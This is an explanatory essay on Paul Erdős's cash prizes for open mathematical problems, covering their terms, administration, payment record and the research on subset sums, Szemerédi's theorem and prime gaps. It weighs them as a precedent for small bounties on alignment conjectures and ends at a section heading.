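# Erdős's cash prizes for open problems as a precedent for small bounties in AI alignment

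## Erdős, his problems and the question of precedent

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of how finite collections can be arranged and counted. He wrote about 1,500 papers and posed far more problems than he could solve. He offered prizes of about $10 to $10,000 for the first solution to some of them. A few of his problems shaped whole areas of research, and since late 2025 people have used AI to solve many others. Alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, also has open theoretical questions. Whether Erdős's prizes are a good precedent for small bounties in alignment depends on what they did for mathematics, which is hard to establish.

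After leaving the University of Notre Dame in 1952, Erdős had no settled base but regularly visited several institutions, according to *Happy 100th Birthday, Paul Erdős* (2013). He lived out of a suitcase, stayed with friends, owned almost nothing and gave away most of what he earned. He paid the prizes out of his own pocket, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He died of a heart attack in Warsaw while attending a mathematics conference.

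Erdős posed his problems in papers, letters and lectures. *Paul Erdos and an Infinity of Problems* (2020) mentions one that he offered $25 for in the middle of a talk, which he thought was tricky but not especially difficult. He preferred questions that needed few definitions. Ronald Graham, a mathematician and longtime friend, recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* that Erdős would describe a nice problem he had thought about for a while without success, then guess at a prize of $25 or possibly $100.

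An Erdős problem is any question that Erdős posed or repeatedly promoted, even if someone else thought of it first. A priced problem is one for which he offered money in print. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a public online catalogue of Erdős problems in 2023. By September 2026 it held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

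Erdős's cash prizes continued a custom from the Polish cafés of the early twentieth century, according to Quanta Magazine. Young mathematicians there posed problems to one another over brandy and coffee, wrote conjectures on the marble tabletops, and often offered a bottle of wine or a good meal for solving a new problem. A bottle of wine is a small reward for weeks of work, but offering one could set a question apart, since the person offering it evidently wanted the answer and did not have it. Many of Erdős's own offers were worth little more, so it is unclear how much the money itself added.

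Both the wine and Erdős's dollars were bounties, rewards promised in advance to whoever first answered a stated question. For the best-known honours in mathematics, a committee instead reviews finished work and rewards some of it. Endre Szemerédi received both kinds of reward for largely the same work: $1,000 from Erdős in 1974 and, decades later, the Abel Prize, often compared to a Nobel. Only the $1,000 was offered before he had his proof. Because a bounty names its question, it can draw people to that question, while a committee's award can at most encourage good work of the sort committees tend to like.

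### A question that a stranger can check

A bounty needs a question whose answer people can agree on. One of Erdős's oldest problems is an example. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace it to 1931, when he was 18, and quote him calling it "perhaps my first serious problem".

A set of whole numbers has distinct subset sums if no two of its subsets have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4} qualifies, because its eight subsets, counting the empty one, add up to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The set {1, 2, 3} does not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Powers of two always work, since every whole number has exactly one binary expansion, but they grow quickly, and the largest of the first n powers is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős wanted to know whether the largest number in a set of n numbers with distinct subset sums could be much smaller than that.

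With four numbers, one can do slightly better than the powers of two, which reach 8. *A Construction for Sets of Integers with Distinct Subset Sums* (Bohman, 1998) gives the example {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is 7. Its sixteen totals are 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21, all different. A largest number of 6 is impossible, because there are only fifteen ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 6, and each contains two subsets with the same total.

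So {3, 5, 6, 7} is a counterexample (a single case that disproves a general statement) to the claim that powers of two are always the tightest choice. Erdős's own conjecture (a precise statement that someone believes or suspects is true but nobody has yet proved) was weaker. It says that there is some fixed fraction c, possibly quite small, such that the largest of n numbers with distinct subset sums is always at least c·2ⁿ. In *Some of My Favourite Problems in Number Theory, Combinatorics, and Geometry*, Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

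Computers have found the exact optimum for small sets. *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums* (Notik, 2026) lists the values below.

| How many numbers (n) | Largest, using powers of two | Smallest possible largest number | The same, divided by 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 16 | 13 | 0.406 |
| 8 | 128 | 84 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 512 | 309 | 0.302 |

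The conjecture concerns the ratio in the last column, which can never rise as n grows. Bohman describes a trick that shows why, which is to double every number in a set and then include one odd number. Totals that use the odd number are odd and the rest are even, so there are still no two subsets with the same total. For example, {3, 5, 6, 7} becomes {1, 6, 10, 12, 14}, which has one more member and twice the maximum. Repeating the step shows that a ratio of 7/16 can be achieved for every larger n. The open question was whether the ratio levels off somewhere above zero.

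A proof that it does would have to cover infinitely many sets in one argument. The following argument does this for a weaker claim. If a set has n members, none larger than N, its 2ⁿ totals are all different and lie between 0 and nN. That range contains nN + 1 whole numbers, so nN + 1 is at least 2ⁿ, and N is at least (2ⁿ − 1)/n. For ten numbers, this guarantees a maximum of at least 103, while the smallest possible maximum is 309.

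In the mid-1950s Erdős and Leo Moser proved a stronger bound by looking at how the totals are distributed. If a subset is chosen by tossing a coin for each number, the standard deviation of its total is at most N√n/2, because no member exceeds N. At least three quarters of the totals must then lie within two standard deviations of the average, in a range of length at most 2N√n. These totals are all different whole numbers, so N must be at least a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ/√n. This is a partial result, meaning a proved step towards a problem that does not resolve it. Resolving a problem means settling it by proof, disproof or a full answer. The remaining gap is a factor of √n, which is ten for a hundred numbers.

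Other mathematicians worked from the opposite side, building tighter sets. John Conway and Richard Guy got the ratio down to about 0.235 in 1967, Fred Lunnon to 0.221 in the 1980s, and Bohman to 0.22002. Each result showed only that c, if it exists, must be smaller than the ratio reached. To disprove Erdős's conjecture, someone would have to show that the ratio can fall below every positive fraction, however small.

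In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra produced such a disproof during tests that Adamczewski and Bloom ran. It showed that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest member is below that fraction of 2ⁿ, which nothing in the table suggested. The argument gave no indication of how big the sets must be. Notik reports that Toledo has since made part of it explicit and obtained a set of 1,701 numbers with a ratio of 0.217967, barely under Bohman's figure. *A Negative Answer to the Erdős-Sárkőzy Question* (Costa, 2026) uses the same construction to settle a related problem.

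### Letting a machine check the proof

Anyone can check fifteen small sets by hand, but long proofs are harder to check, and few experts are available to read them. Lean is a computer language and program that lets a machine check every step of a proof. Somebody first has to write a formal statement of the problem in a language such as Lean, so that the machine can check whether a given proof proves it.

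Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1* contains a Lean version of the subset sums conjecture. The conjecture is that there is a number C greater than 0 such that, for every N other than 0 and every set of n numbers from 1 to N with distinct subset sums, N is larger than C times 2ⁿ. The phrase "other than 0" is needed because the empty set with N = 0 would otherwise make the statement false, and Lean would accept a one-line disproof that left the real question open. Machine checking removes most of the doubt about the proof, but someone still has to judge whether the statement is worded correctly.

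Once the wording is fixed, the checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used accepts a submission only if it proves that exact statement, with no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones. They allowed a proof of the conjecture or of its negation, much as Erdős had offered his $500 for either outcome. They also note that a conjecture might in principle be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms, in which case nobody could pass the test.

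### What a precedent could show

Much alignment work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves, and adjust it. Their tests cover only the situations they thought to try, and a capable system may meet others. Some researchers therefore also want a theory, with parts of it stated as alignment conjectures: precise mathematical statements whose truth or falsity should inform work on alignment. A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody tried, and the history of subset sums shows the risk of extrapolating from the cases within reach. A mathematician who has never thought about AI can also work on a precise conjecture and tell when it is resolved.

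Somebody first has to turn a worry about how AI systems behave into mathematics, and a proof of the resulting statement is only as useful as the translation is good. Erdős didn't have this difficulty with his conjecture about subset sums, because subset sums were what he wanted to know about.

People who cite Erdős as a precedent for small bounties in alignment could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

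People who cite Erdős's prizes as a precedent may mean only that small bounties can accompany good research. A few well-documented cases are enough to show this. For example, Erdős offered $500 for the subset sums problem, and work on it has produced theorems and, eventually, a surprising answer.

Or they may mean that the bounties caused good research, so that without the money the work would have come later or not at all. Histories of solved problems cannot establish this on their own. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, Erdős set his prices by how important or difficult he thought a problem was, so his priced problems would probably have drawn more attention than the rest even without prizes. His reputation also drew people, and lately the catalogue has too. There is some evidence that the subset sums problem could attract people without a prize. In *Some of My Favourite Problems Which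 Recently Have Been Solved*, Erdős (1982) recalled that he published the conjecture only in the late 1950s and that Moser had by then rediscovered it, so Moser cannot have come to it through a printed offer. The disproof came out of a test of AI systems on problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty, many of them with no prize attached. A comparison of priced and unpriced problems of similar difficulty, or testimony from solvers about why they started, would be better evidence that money had an effect.

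The most ambitious claim is that small bounties would have the same effect on alignment as they had on combinatorics and number theory. Proof that Erdős's prizes motivated mathematicians would not establish this. It depends on whether alignment has questions as exact as his, posed by someone whose taste other researchers trust, and on whether the people able to answer them would spend their time on them for a few hundred dollars. The most direct evidence would come from bounties on alignment questions, but few so far have resembled Erdős's.

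## What Erdős offered, on what terms, and who has paid

Erdős seldom wrote more than a sentence about a prize. A typical offer in his papers is 500 dollars "for a proof or disproof", with no deadline, no named judge and no rule about shared credit. He could settle doubtful cases himself while he was alive, but since his death in 1996 other people have had to work out what he promised.

### What the prices meant

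Erdős's prizes in graph theory, the study of points and the lines that join them, are a fair sample of what he usually offered. In 1998 Graham and his wife, the mathematician Fan Chung, published a book of about 200 Erdős problems in the field. UC San Diego's *All Problems*, part of an online continuation of the book, has 175 entries and lists prizes for 20 of them. One prize is $25, seven are $100, six are $250, four are $500 and two are $1,000, for a total of $6,225, counting the higher figure where an entry gives two.

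The list leaves out some prices that Erdős offered, including one for a conjecture he made with Vance Faber and László Lovász at a party in Boulder, Colorado, in September 1972. They conjectured that if n sets have n elements each, and any two sets share at most one element, then n colours are enough to colour the elements so that no set contains the same colour twice. The problem looked easy, and Erdős first offered $50. By 1979 he had raised the price to $500, as he explained in *On the Combinatorial Problems Which I Would Most Like to See Solved*. He now thought the problem was very difficult, and he added that the increase was "not due to inflation". The offer was still $500 in the mid-1990s, when American consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1979.

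The size of a prize could therefore reflect how long a problem had gone unsolved, as well as how hard it had looked at first. UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* reproduces a passage in which Erdős made the same connection. He compared some problems to marshmallows, which give a few moments' enjoyment, and others to acorns, which can grow into oaks. He could not guarantee that his favourite problems were acorns, but many had gone unsolved for decades despite the efforts of good mathematicians, and had often acquired a cash reward along the way. He took this as a sign that they might need new ideas.

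Erdős raised his prizes for a series of questions about infinite ordered sets as the easier cases were solved. He recalled in 1982 that he had offered Ernst Specker $20 in November 1954 for an answer to the first. Specker soon sent him a proof. The following summer Specker found that the statement he had proved was false for a run of further cases, and that neither his proof nor his disproof worked for the case after those. Erdős offered $250 for that case, and C. C. Chang settled it in 1970. Erdős then offered $250 for the next open case and $1,000 for a complete answer.

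Erdős kept his largest prizes for problems he thought might still be unsolved when he died. In 1979 he offered $3,000 for settling whether every set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain arbitrarily long evenly spaced runs. He offered $10,000 for a precise formula for how large a set can be without containing such a run of a given length, a problem he called "probably enormously difficult". He offered another $10,000 for answering a question about gaps between prime numbers.

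Prices also varied for no stated reason. The Ramsey number r(t) is the size of the smallest party that guarantees t mutual acquaintances or t mutual strangers, so r(3) is 6. These numbers grow roughly exponentially, and Erdős wanted to know whether the t-th root of r(t) approaches a limit as t grows, and what the limit is. He knew only that any limit had to lie between √2 and 4. In 1979 he offered $100 for a proof that the limit exists, which he thought might be easy, and $500 for its value. In the mid-1990s the first price was still $100 but the second had dropped to $250, the figure that UC San Diego also gives. Bloom warns in the catalogue's FAQ that Erdős was not always consistent, and shows the highest sum on record for each problem. The prices are one well-informed person's rough ranking, and a gap between $250 and $500 may mean very little.

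Erdős considered more than difficulty when he offered prizes. In a paper from the mid-1990s he offered $100 for a conjecture he had made with Brendan McKay, remarking that people had almost completely forgotten it and that it was perhaps not difficult. He seems to have used the money to draw attention to a neglected question. In the same paper he admired a problem of Walter Taylor's and said he would certainly have offered $1,000 for it had it been his own, but he had to restrict his offers to his own problems "to avoid financial ruin". In 1979, however, he had offered prizes for a problem posed by Paul Turán, $500 for a single case and $1,000 for the whole problem.

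### Proof, disproof and something in between

For most of the problems, Erdős offered the same prize for a proof as for a disproof. This makes sense for a sponsor who wants to know the answer, because solvers gain nothing by guessing which result the sponsor hopes for. It also protects a sponsor whose conjecture is false, since solvers have no reason to keep looking for a proof once a counterexample looks likely.

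Erdős sometimes offered different sums for a proof and a disproof. For the Ramsey limit he added a third prize in the mid-1990s, $1,000 for a proof that the limit does not exist, compared with $100 for a proof that it does. He called this "really a joke", since he was certain that the limit existed. Elsewhere in the paper he considered arrangements of n points in the plane in which every point has at least k others at the same distance from it. He suspected that the largest possible k grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, and offered $500 for a proof but only $100 for a counterexample. He gave no reason, but he may have thought that a counterexample would be easier to find, or he may just have wanted the theorem more.

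Erdős sometimes offered prizes for less than a full answer. He and Stefan Burr could solve only the simplest case of a question about sums of whole numbers, and he promised $250 for "any non-trivial result". On another question, he had proved that a certain kind of sequence exists without constructing one, and he offered $100 for an explicit example. In 1982 he attached a $300 prize to his conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points, and said he would also pay for a weaker bound.

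Such terms encourage people to send in partial results, but someone has to judge those results. "Any non-trivial result" is clear to two mathematicians who know the problem and trust each other, but it would be hard to apply if hundreds of strangers sent in small improvements.

Erdős also rewarded progress for which he had promised nothing. About 1990 Jeff Kahn came close to proving the conjecture about n sets by showing that slightly more than n colours are enough, with an excess that becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. Erdős "immediately gave him a consolation prize of 100 dollars", a fifth of the full prize. He gave another $100 to Alexandr Kostochka for improving a bound in a different problem, for which the full prize was $1,000. He left the main prize on offer in both cases. According to the catalogue Erdős Problems, a later team proved the colouring conjecture for all sufficiently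 large n. Neil Hindman had already proved it for n below 10, but a finite, perhaps very large, number of cases remained in between, so a strict judge could still call the problem unsolved.

Graham faced a similar choice after Erdős's death over the "happy ending" problem, which carried a $500 prize. It asks how many points, no three of them on a line, guarantee that some k of them are the corners of a convex polygon. George Szekeres conjectured that the answer is 2ᵏ⁻² + 1, and a new result came very close to that formula. Graham told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that he admired the work and would like to reward it somehow, but that if he paid for a near-proof, "it's hard to know where to draw the line".

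Erdős paid Kahn at once, although Kahn had not proved the full conjecture either. Erdős could be as generous as he liked because the money was his own. Graham was administering prizes that Erdős had promised, and the next claimant could have cited any exception he made. A bounty meant to continue after its founder's death probably needs either a strict rule or a separate, openly discretionary sum for partial results.

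### Who has paid

Erdős had little money to pay with, according to Scientific American's *This Nomadic Eccentric Was the Most Prolific Mathematician in History*. The offers in his 1979 paper alone total more than $18,000. When he won the $50,000 Wolf Prize in 1984, he gave all but $750 to relatives and to a scholarship fund in memory of his mother, according to Bellevue College's *Paul Erdös*. He could afford his promises only because most of the problems with large prizes stayed unsolved, and he knew it. Erdős's *On Some Problems in Number Theory* offers 15,000 francs for the question about reciprocals. He said there that he did not expect to pay it in his lifetime and should leave some money for it when he "left".

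While Erdős was alive, Graham deposited his cheques, paid his bills, kept track of the prize money he owed and sent it to the winners. After Erdős died, Graham controlled a small fund that Erdős had left for the prizes. It did not cover everything, and when five mathematicians earned the $10,000 prize for their work on prime gaps, Graham contributed $5,000 himself. He told Quanta Magazine that Erdős had thought the amount perhaps a bit "rash" even when he first offered it.

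Graham died in 2020. The Combinatorics Foundation, a nonprofit in Iowa, now handles claims through the mathematician Steve Butler. In *Erdős Problems*, the foundation promises to honour the rewards "within reason" and sets out the conditions that Erdős never wrote down.

The offer must appear in one of Erdős's own publications. Offers known only from lectures, conversations, blackboards, rumours or other people's recollections do not count. Specker's $20 was a spoken offer that reached print only decades after he had earned it. The rule excludes invented promises, but also some real ones. It does not determine which prize applies when two papers give different amounts, as they do for finding the value of the Ramsey limit.

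Mathematicians must also have confirmed and accepted the solution, which requires at least publication in a reputable, peer-reviewed journal. This leaves the checking to referees, whom the Foundation does not have to pay. A proof checked in Lean would still have to be published in a journal, and a solver may wait a long time for a verdict, whereas Erdős was much quicker, at least with Kahn.

A solution wins the money only if no earlier one has appeared in a similar venue, so someone who independently rediscovers an old answer gets nothing. This matters because Erdős scattered his questions over hundreds of papers, and people have sometimes answered one without realising that it was his or that someone had already answered it.

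Even a solver who meets every condition has no legal claim to a prize. The Foundation may pay all of it, part of it or none, and may split it if the solution depended on several key people. An even split of the prime gaps prize, for example, would have given each of the five winners $2,000. The prizes depend on the reputation of the people who administer them, as they once depended on Erdős's. That seems to have been enough for mathematicians, who knew him or knew somebody who did. A new sponsor without such a reputation would probably have to set the money aside where people could see it.

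### How often anyone has collected

Quanta Magazine reported in 2017 that Chung and Graham had paid for three of the roughly 200 problems in their book since 1998. Most of the 200 never had a price. If about 20 did, as the online list suggests, about 15 per cent of the priced problems earned a payment in those 19 years. The figure is uncertain, because the list omits some prices and may have dropped some problems after people solved them. The list marks one priced problem as solved, a $100 question that Linyuan Lu answered in 2008. The prime gaps prize was in addition to the three, since that problem belongs to number theory.

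Later payments are harder to trace. The Foundation's page gives its rules but names no winners. Quanta Magazine wrote in August 2026 that the Foundation, an Iowa nonprofit, had promised to pay the bounties, but did not mention any payment. A solution to a prize problem doesn't show that the prize was paid, because the solver still has to publish it, find the offer in print and write to Butler, and some may not bother for $100.

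### Illustration: the yearly cost of a hundred promises

Suppose a sponsor promises $500 for each of 100 problems, or $50,000 in all. Three payments on about 20 problems with prizes over 19 years is a rate of roughly 0.8 per cent per problem per year. At that rate, the sponsor would pay for an average of 0.8 problems a year, or about $400. If the solutions came independently, the sponsor would pay nothing in about 45 per cent of years.

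The average yearly cost is a poor guide to how much money to keep in reserve. If a new method solved ten of the problems in one year, the sponsor would owe $5,000, more than twelve times the average. If somebody solved all of them, the sponsor would owe $50,000. The rate in this example also predates AI that can solve such problems, so a sponsor who relied on it today could owe much more than expected.

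Unequal prizes increase the risk that a sponsor cannot pay. The single payment for prime gaps was larger than all the sums on the UC San Diego list combined, and it was the one that Erdős's fund could not cover alone, so Graham paid half. A sponsor can limit this risk by capping the total, setting an end date or keeping the full amount in reserve, but Erdős did none of these.

### Illustration: the hourly wage in a $500 prize

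Szemerédi told Kang (2012), in *The 2012 Abel Laureate Endre Szemerédi and His Celebrated Work*, that his success ratio on the problems he worked on was about 1 to 10. The table shows what a $500 prize comes to per hour for a solver who is sure to succeed and for one with a one-in-ten chance.

| Hours of work | Certain to succeed | One chance in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| 100 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
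| 500 (about three months) | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| 2,000 (about a year) | $0.25 | $0.025 |

Even these figures are generous, because they leave out the risk that somebody else solves the problem first. A solver with two co-authors would also receive only a third as much. Erdős (1989), in *Problems and Results on Extremal Problems in Number Theory, Geometry, and Combinatorics*, offered $500 for each of two conjectures about distances between points and admitted that there were "easier ways of earning 1000 dollars". The prizes were reasonable pay only for problems that a good mathematician could solve in a few days, and he offered $25 for most of those.

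The wage excludes a solver's other rewards. A mathematician with a university post already draws a salary for research, so the prize is extra income. Solving a known Erdős problem also brings a publication and some fame among colleagues. A few hundred dollars could not pay for the time, so if the money had any influence, it was probably on which problem such a person chose to work on.

### Why people worked on them

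The best-known testimony that the money mattered concerns Szemerédi, who won his $1,000 for proving that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced runs of every length. According to Graham, he took the problem on because "he said he could certainly use the money". This is easy to believe, as $1,000 must have been a lot of money in Hungary in the early 1970s. But Graham was recalling what Szemerédi had said, and Quanta Magazine published the remark more than 40 years later.

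In the interview with Kang, Szemerédi traced his work on the problem to an embarrassing mistake. As a young man he showed Erdős a proof he was very proud of. Erdős pointed out that it assumed something nobody had yet proved, that such a set must contain four evenly spaced numbers. The rest of the argument repeated a result Euler had obtained about 250 years earlier. Szemerédi felt he had to make up for the mistake, "because Erdős was the God". He found a new proof for runs of three, then proved the case of four and lectured on it in Nottingham, after Erdős arranged an invitation there in 1967. He reached the general theorem in 1973. He did not mention the prize in the interview, and Kang did not ask about it.

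Both stories can be true. Shame may have got Szemerédi started, and the $1,000 may have helped to keep him going, especially since the prize was for the general theorem and he had spent years on special cases. He also told Kang that he found it hard to give up a problem once he had begun. Both accounts date from long after the event, so it would be rash to choose between them. Even if Graham remembered perfectly, the remark shows only that money was one of Szemerédi's reasons, not that he would have left the problem alone without it. Szemerédi's own version suggests that he was working on it for other reasons.

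What winners did with their cheques is better evidence in one respect, because it concerns behaviour. Graham used to say that for years hardly anyone cashed them, according to *Ron Graham, 1935–2020* (2020). Winners framed and displayed them instead, which suited Graham because it saved Erdős money. Then colour photocopiers arrived in the 1970s, and people began to cash the cheque and frame the copy. Winners evidently valued the souvenir more than the cash, but were happy to have both. This is only weak evidence of why they started work, and it doesn't cover the people who tried and failed.

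Lee, a professor at the Korea Institute for Advanced Study, takes the firmest opposing view in *The $25 problem*, writing that the money was never the point and that solving one of the problems was an honour in itself. That fits the framed cheques, though "never" is too strong if Graham was right about Szemerédi. The Combinatorics Foundation describes the rewards as one of the ways Erdős got people to work on his problems. It continues them to encourage more work, but its founders give no figures to show that the prizes have this effect.

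Nearly all of this testimony comes from winners or friends of Erdős. Nobody seems to have asked the people who chose between two of his problems and took the one with a prize, or those who saw $100 on offer and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, though they could say the most about the effect of the money.

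## How four priced problems shaped later research

Nobody can now say how many people Erdős's prizes drew to his problems, but what came of the work is easier to trace. Four of the priced problems have unusually full histories. They concern evenly spaced numbers, gaps between primes, distances between points, and sequences of plus and minus ones.

Erdős compared problems to marshmallows and acorns, and warned that an innocent-looking problem often gives no hint of which it is. The passage, as it appears in Kovač's *The problem-solving legacy of Paul Erdős* (2025), also says that a well-chosen problem can isolate an essential difficulty in a field and so become a benchmark for its progress. Graham, in *Paul Erdős and his problems* (1999), credited Erdős with more foresight, describing an "uncanny instinct" for problems that were both attackable and "enabling", meaning that a solution would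 lead to a significant advance. If Erdős could pick out such problems beforehand, a sponsor with similar taste might manage it too, but if people recognise them only afterwards, a list of famous successes is little help in choosing the next ones.

### Evenly spaced numbers in dense sets

In 1936 Erdős and Turán asked how many of the numbers from 1 to N one can choose without any k of them being evenly spaced. For k = 3, one can choose at most 4 of the first 5 numbers (1, 2, 4 and 5), 8 of the first 14, and 16 of the first 41. The share falls from 80 per cent to 57 and then 39. They conjectured that, for every k, this share falls to zero as N grows. Any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, would then contain evenly spaced runs of every length. Szemerédi won $1,000 for proving the conjecture.

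Klaus Roth proved the case of three in 1953 by comparing the set with a random set of the same density. A random set containing one number in ten has about a thousandth of all possible three-term runs, and any set with roughly that many certainly has one. If a set has far fewer, Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, shows that its members bunch together along some long, evenly spaced sequence. Roth then repeated the argument inside that sequence, where the set is denser. The density rises each time but cannot pass 100 per cent, so repeating the argument must eventually turn up a run.

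The same argument fails for runs of four, because a set can look random when compared with every simple wave and still have a quadratic pattern that changes the number of runs. Szemerédi instead reasoned directly about finite sets and graphs. One part of his proof grew into the regularity lemma, which he published in general form in 1978. It states that the points of any large graph can be divided into a limited number of groups so that, between most pairs of groups, the lines are spread about as evenly as if they were drawn at random. Mathematicians can therefore prove many facts about all large graphs by checking them for nearly random ones. Computer scientists use the lemma to show that a program can judge some properties of a huge network from a small sample.

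Hillel Furstenberg found an entirely different proof in 1977. He represented a dense set of numbers as a system that evolves over time, so that evenly spaced members of the set corresponded to moments when the system returns close to where it was. This let him use ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of such systems. He and Yitzhak Katznelson soon extended the theorem to higher dimensions, where any dense set of grid points contains a copy of every finite pattern, scaled up or down. Around 2000 Timothy Gowers repaired Roth's approach by inventing measures of randomness, now standard in the field, that also detect quadratic and more complicated patterns.

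In a 2008 paper, Ben Green and Terence Tao used Szemerédi's theorem to prove that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of every length. The theorem does not apply to the primes directly, because their share of the whole numbers shrinks to zero. Green and Tao therefore placed the primes inside a larger set of numbers with few small factors. The primes make up a fixed share of this set, and Green and Tao showed that it behaves enough like a random set for Szemerédi's theorem to hold inside it.

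Erdős had expected the result about primes to come from another of his problems, which asks whether a set of whole numbers must contain runs of every length if its reciprocals add up to infinity. The reciprocals of the powers of two add up to only 2, but those of the primes have no finite sum, so a positive answer would cover the primes, as well as every set in Szemerédi's theorem. The catalogue Erdős Problems lists a price of $5,000, more than the $3,000 he offered in 1979. It also records that he thought, wrongly, that this conjecture was the "only way to approach" the question about primes.

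Progress on the reciprocal conjecture comes from better bounds in the Erdős–Turán problem. Suppose a set has no run of length k, and let d be the largest share of the numbers up to 2ʲ that such a set can contain. Between 2ʲ⁻¹ and 2ʲ the set has at most d·2ʲ members, each with a reciprocal of at most 2/2ʲ, so they add at most 2d to the sum. If d shrinks like 1/j, the total over all j can still be infinite, as it is for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. If d shrinks slightly faster, like 1/(j(log j)²), the total is finite. Since j is proportional to log N when N = 2ʲ, the conjecture would follow from a proof that the share falls a little faster than 1/log N.

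Gowers's bound holds for every run length. It is a power of 1/log log N, which falls extremely slowly as N grows. Ignoring constants, 1/log N drops below a tenth once N passes about 22,000, but 1/log log N doesn't until N has more than 9,500 digits.

Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask got past the required threshold for runs of three in 2020. Johannes van der Corput had already shown in the 1930s that the primes contain infinitely many of these runs, including 17, 23 and 29, but his proof relied on the special structure of the primes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Landmark Math Proof Clears Hurdle in Top Erdős Conjecture*, Bloom and Sisask's result means that the abundance of the primes is enough to guarantee this. In 2023 Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka proved a far stronger bound, showing that the largest share of the numbers up to N that a set can contain without a run of three falls faster than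 any fixed power of 1/log N.

Longer progressions are harder. The best bound for four terms, which Green and Tao published in 2017, is a small power of 1/log N, but the conjecture needs slightly more than the first power. James Leng, Ashwin Sah and Mehtaab Sawhney improved Gowers's bound for five or more terms in 2024, but their bound is also weaker than 1/log N. MathWorld's *Erdős-Turán Conjecture*, citing the catalogue as of October 2026, describes the reciprocal conjecture as open.

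Szemerédi's paper had 509 citations in the database Mathematical Reviews when Kovač checked in 2025. Kovač himself used the theorem in 2020, with Polona Durcik, to study the spacings of evenly spaced points in dense sets in high dimensions.

### Long gaps between primes

Near a large number X, the average gap between neighbouring primes is about log X, the natural logarithm. Erdős wanted to know how much longer than average a gap can be. Quanta Magazine's *Prime Gap Grows After Decades-Long Lull* gives an elementary way to make a long gap. It starts with the product of all the numbers from 1 to 101. Adding 2 to this product gives a number divisible by 2, adding 3 instead gives one divisible by 3, and so on up to 101, so these 100 consecutive numbers are all composite. But they have 160 digits, and the average gap between primes of that size is about 368, so the run of composites is shorter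 than one would expect to find there anyway.

Better constructions treat the task as a covering puzzle, where the goal is to eliminate every position in as long an interval as possible using only the primes up to some limit. Each prime p can eliminate one set of positions spaced p apart, and the solver chooses where the set starts. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a stretch of integers in which each eliminated position holds a multiple of the prime that eliminated it. If the sets cover the whole interval, every number in that stretch is composite.

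Erik Westzynthius used ideas of this kind to show in 1931 that some gaps exceed the average by any factor one likes. Erdős improved the estimate in 1935, and in 1938 Robert Rankin proved that the largest gap below X is eventually at least a third of

log X · log log X · log log log log X / (log log log X)².

For numbers of 1,000 digits, a third of this expression is about 1,000, which is less than half the average gap, so the result matters only for much larger numbers. Harald Cramér treated the primes as random and guessed that the largest gap is about (log X)², or 5.3 million at 1,000 digits.

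Erdős offered his $10,000 for a proof that an arbitrarily large constant could replace Rankin's one third. Two proofs appeared in August 2014, one by James Maynard and the other by Kevin Ford, Green, Sergei Konyagin and Tao. In Rankin's construction, each prime used late in the process eliminates only one remaining position. The remaining positions are mostly primes, so one late prime can eliminate many of them if they follow a suitable pattern. Ford and his co-authors found such patterns using results on linear equations in primes, which had grown out of Green and Tao's work on evenly spaced primes. Maynard adapted a method he had developed the year before to study unusually small gaps between primes.

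The five then combined their methods in *Long gaps between primes* (Ford, Green and colleagues, 2017). They used the Rödl nibble, a technique from combinatorics that builds an efficient covering by making many small random choices in turn. Vojtěch Rödl had invented it in the 1980s to prove a conjecture of Erdős and Haim Hanani. Ford, Maynard and Tao later reused the paper's covering theorem to find several long gaps in a row.

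The table compares the successive bounds with Rankin's expression, for sufficiently large X.

| Year | Found by | Multiple of Rankin's expression |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Rankin | 1/3 |
| 1997 | János Pintz | about 3.56 |
| 2014 | Maynard; Ford, Green, Konyagin and Tao | any fixed number |
| 2017 | All five together | a constant times log log log X |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | a constant times (log log log X / log log log log X)² |
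| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | a constant times log log X |

Two AI models found the most recent bounds. OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes* gives the second bound, with a complete proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra kept most of Erdős and Rankin's construction but changed the last step. Earlier proofs assigned small primes to the remaining positions, whereas GPT-6 Astra showed that one can shift the interval so that each remaining number has some larger prime factor. OpenAI notes that this approach closely resembles the sieve Maynard and Tao developed for small gaps.

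Tao had tried to keep people working on the problem by offering his own prize. In December 2014, Quanta Magazine reported that he was toying with the idea of rewarding a big enough improvement. According to *Wanted* (Thomas, 2019), he later offered $10,000 to anyone who could improve on the five authors' result. The 2026 bounds would qualify by that description, unless Tao's terms were stricter. OpenAI mentions Erdős's prize but not Tao's.

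The prime gaps problem was worth ten times as much as Szemerédi's, but it has led to less new mathematics so far. Its solution depended mainly on tools built for other purposes, although the covering theorem was a real addition. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, told Quanta Magazine that the recent progress on small and large gaps had made young researchers much more ambitious. Yet *Large gaps between prime numbers* (2017) still called the general picture "very mysterious".

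### How few distances can n points have?

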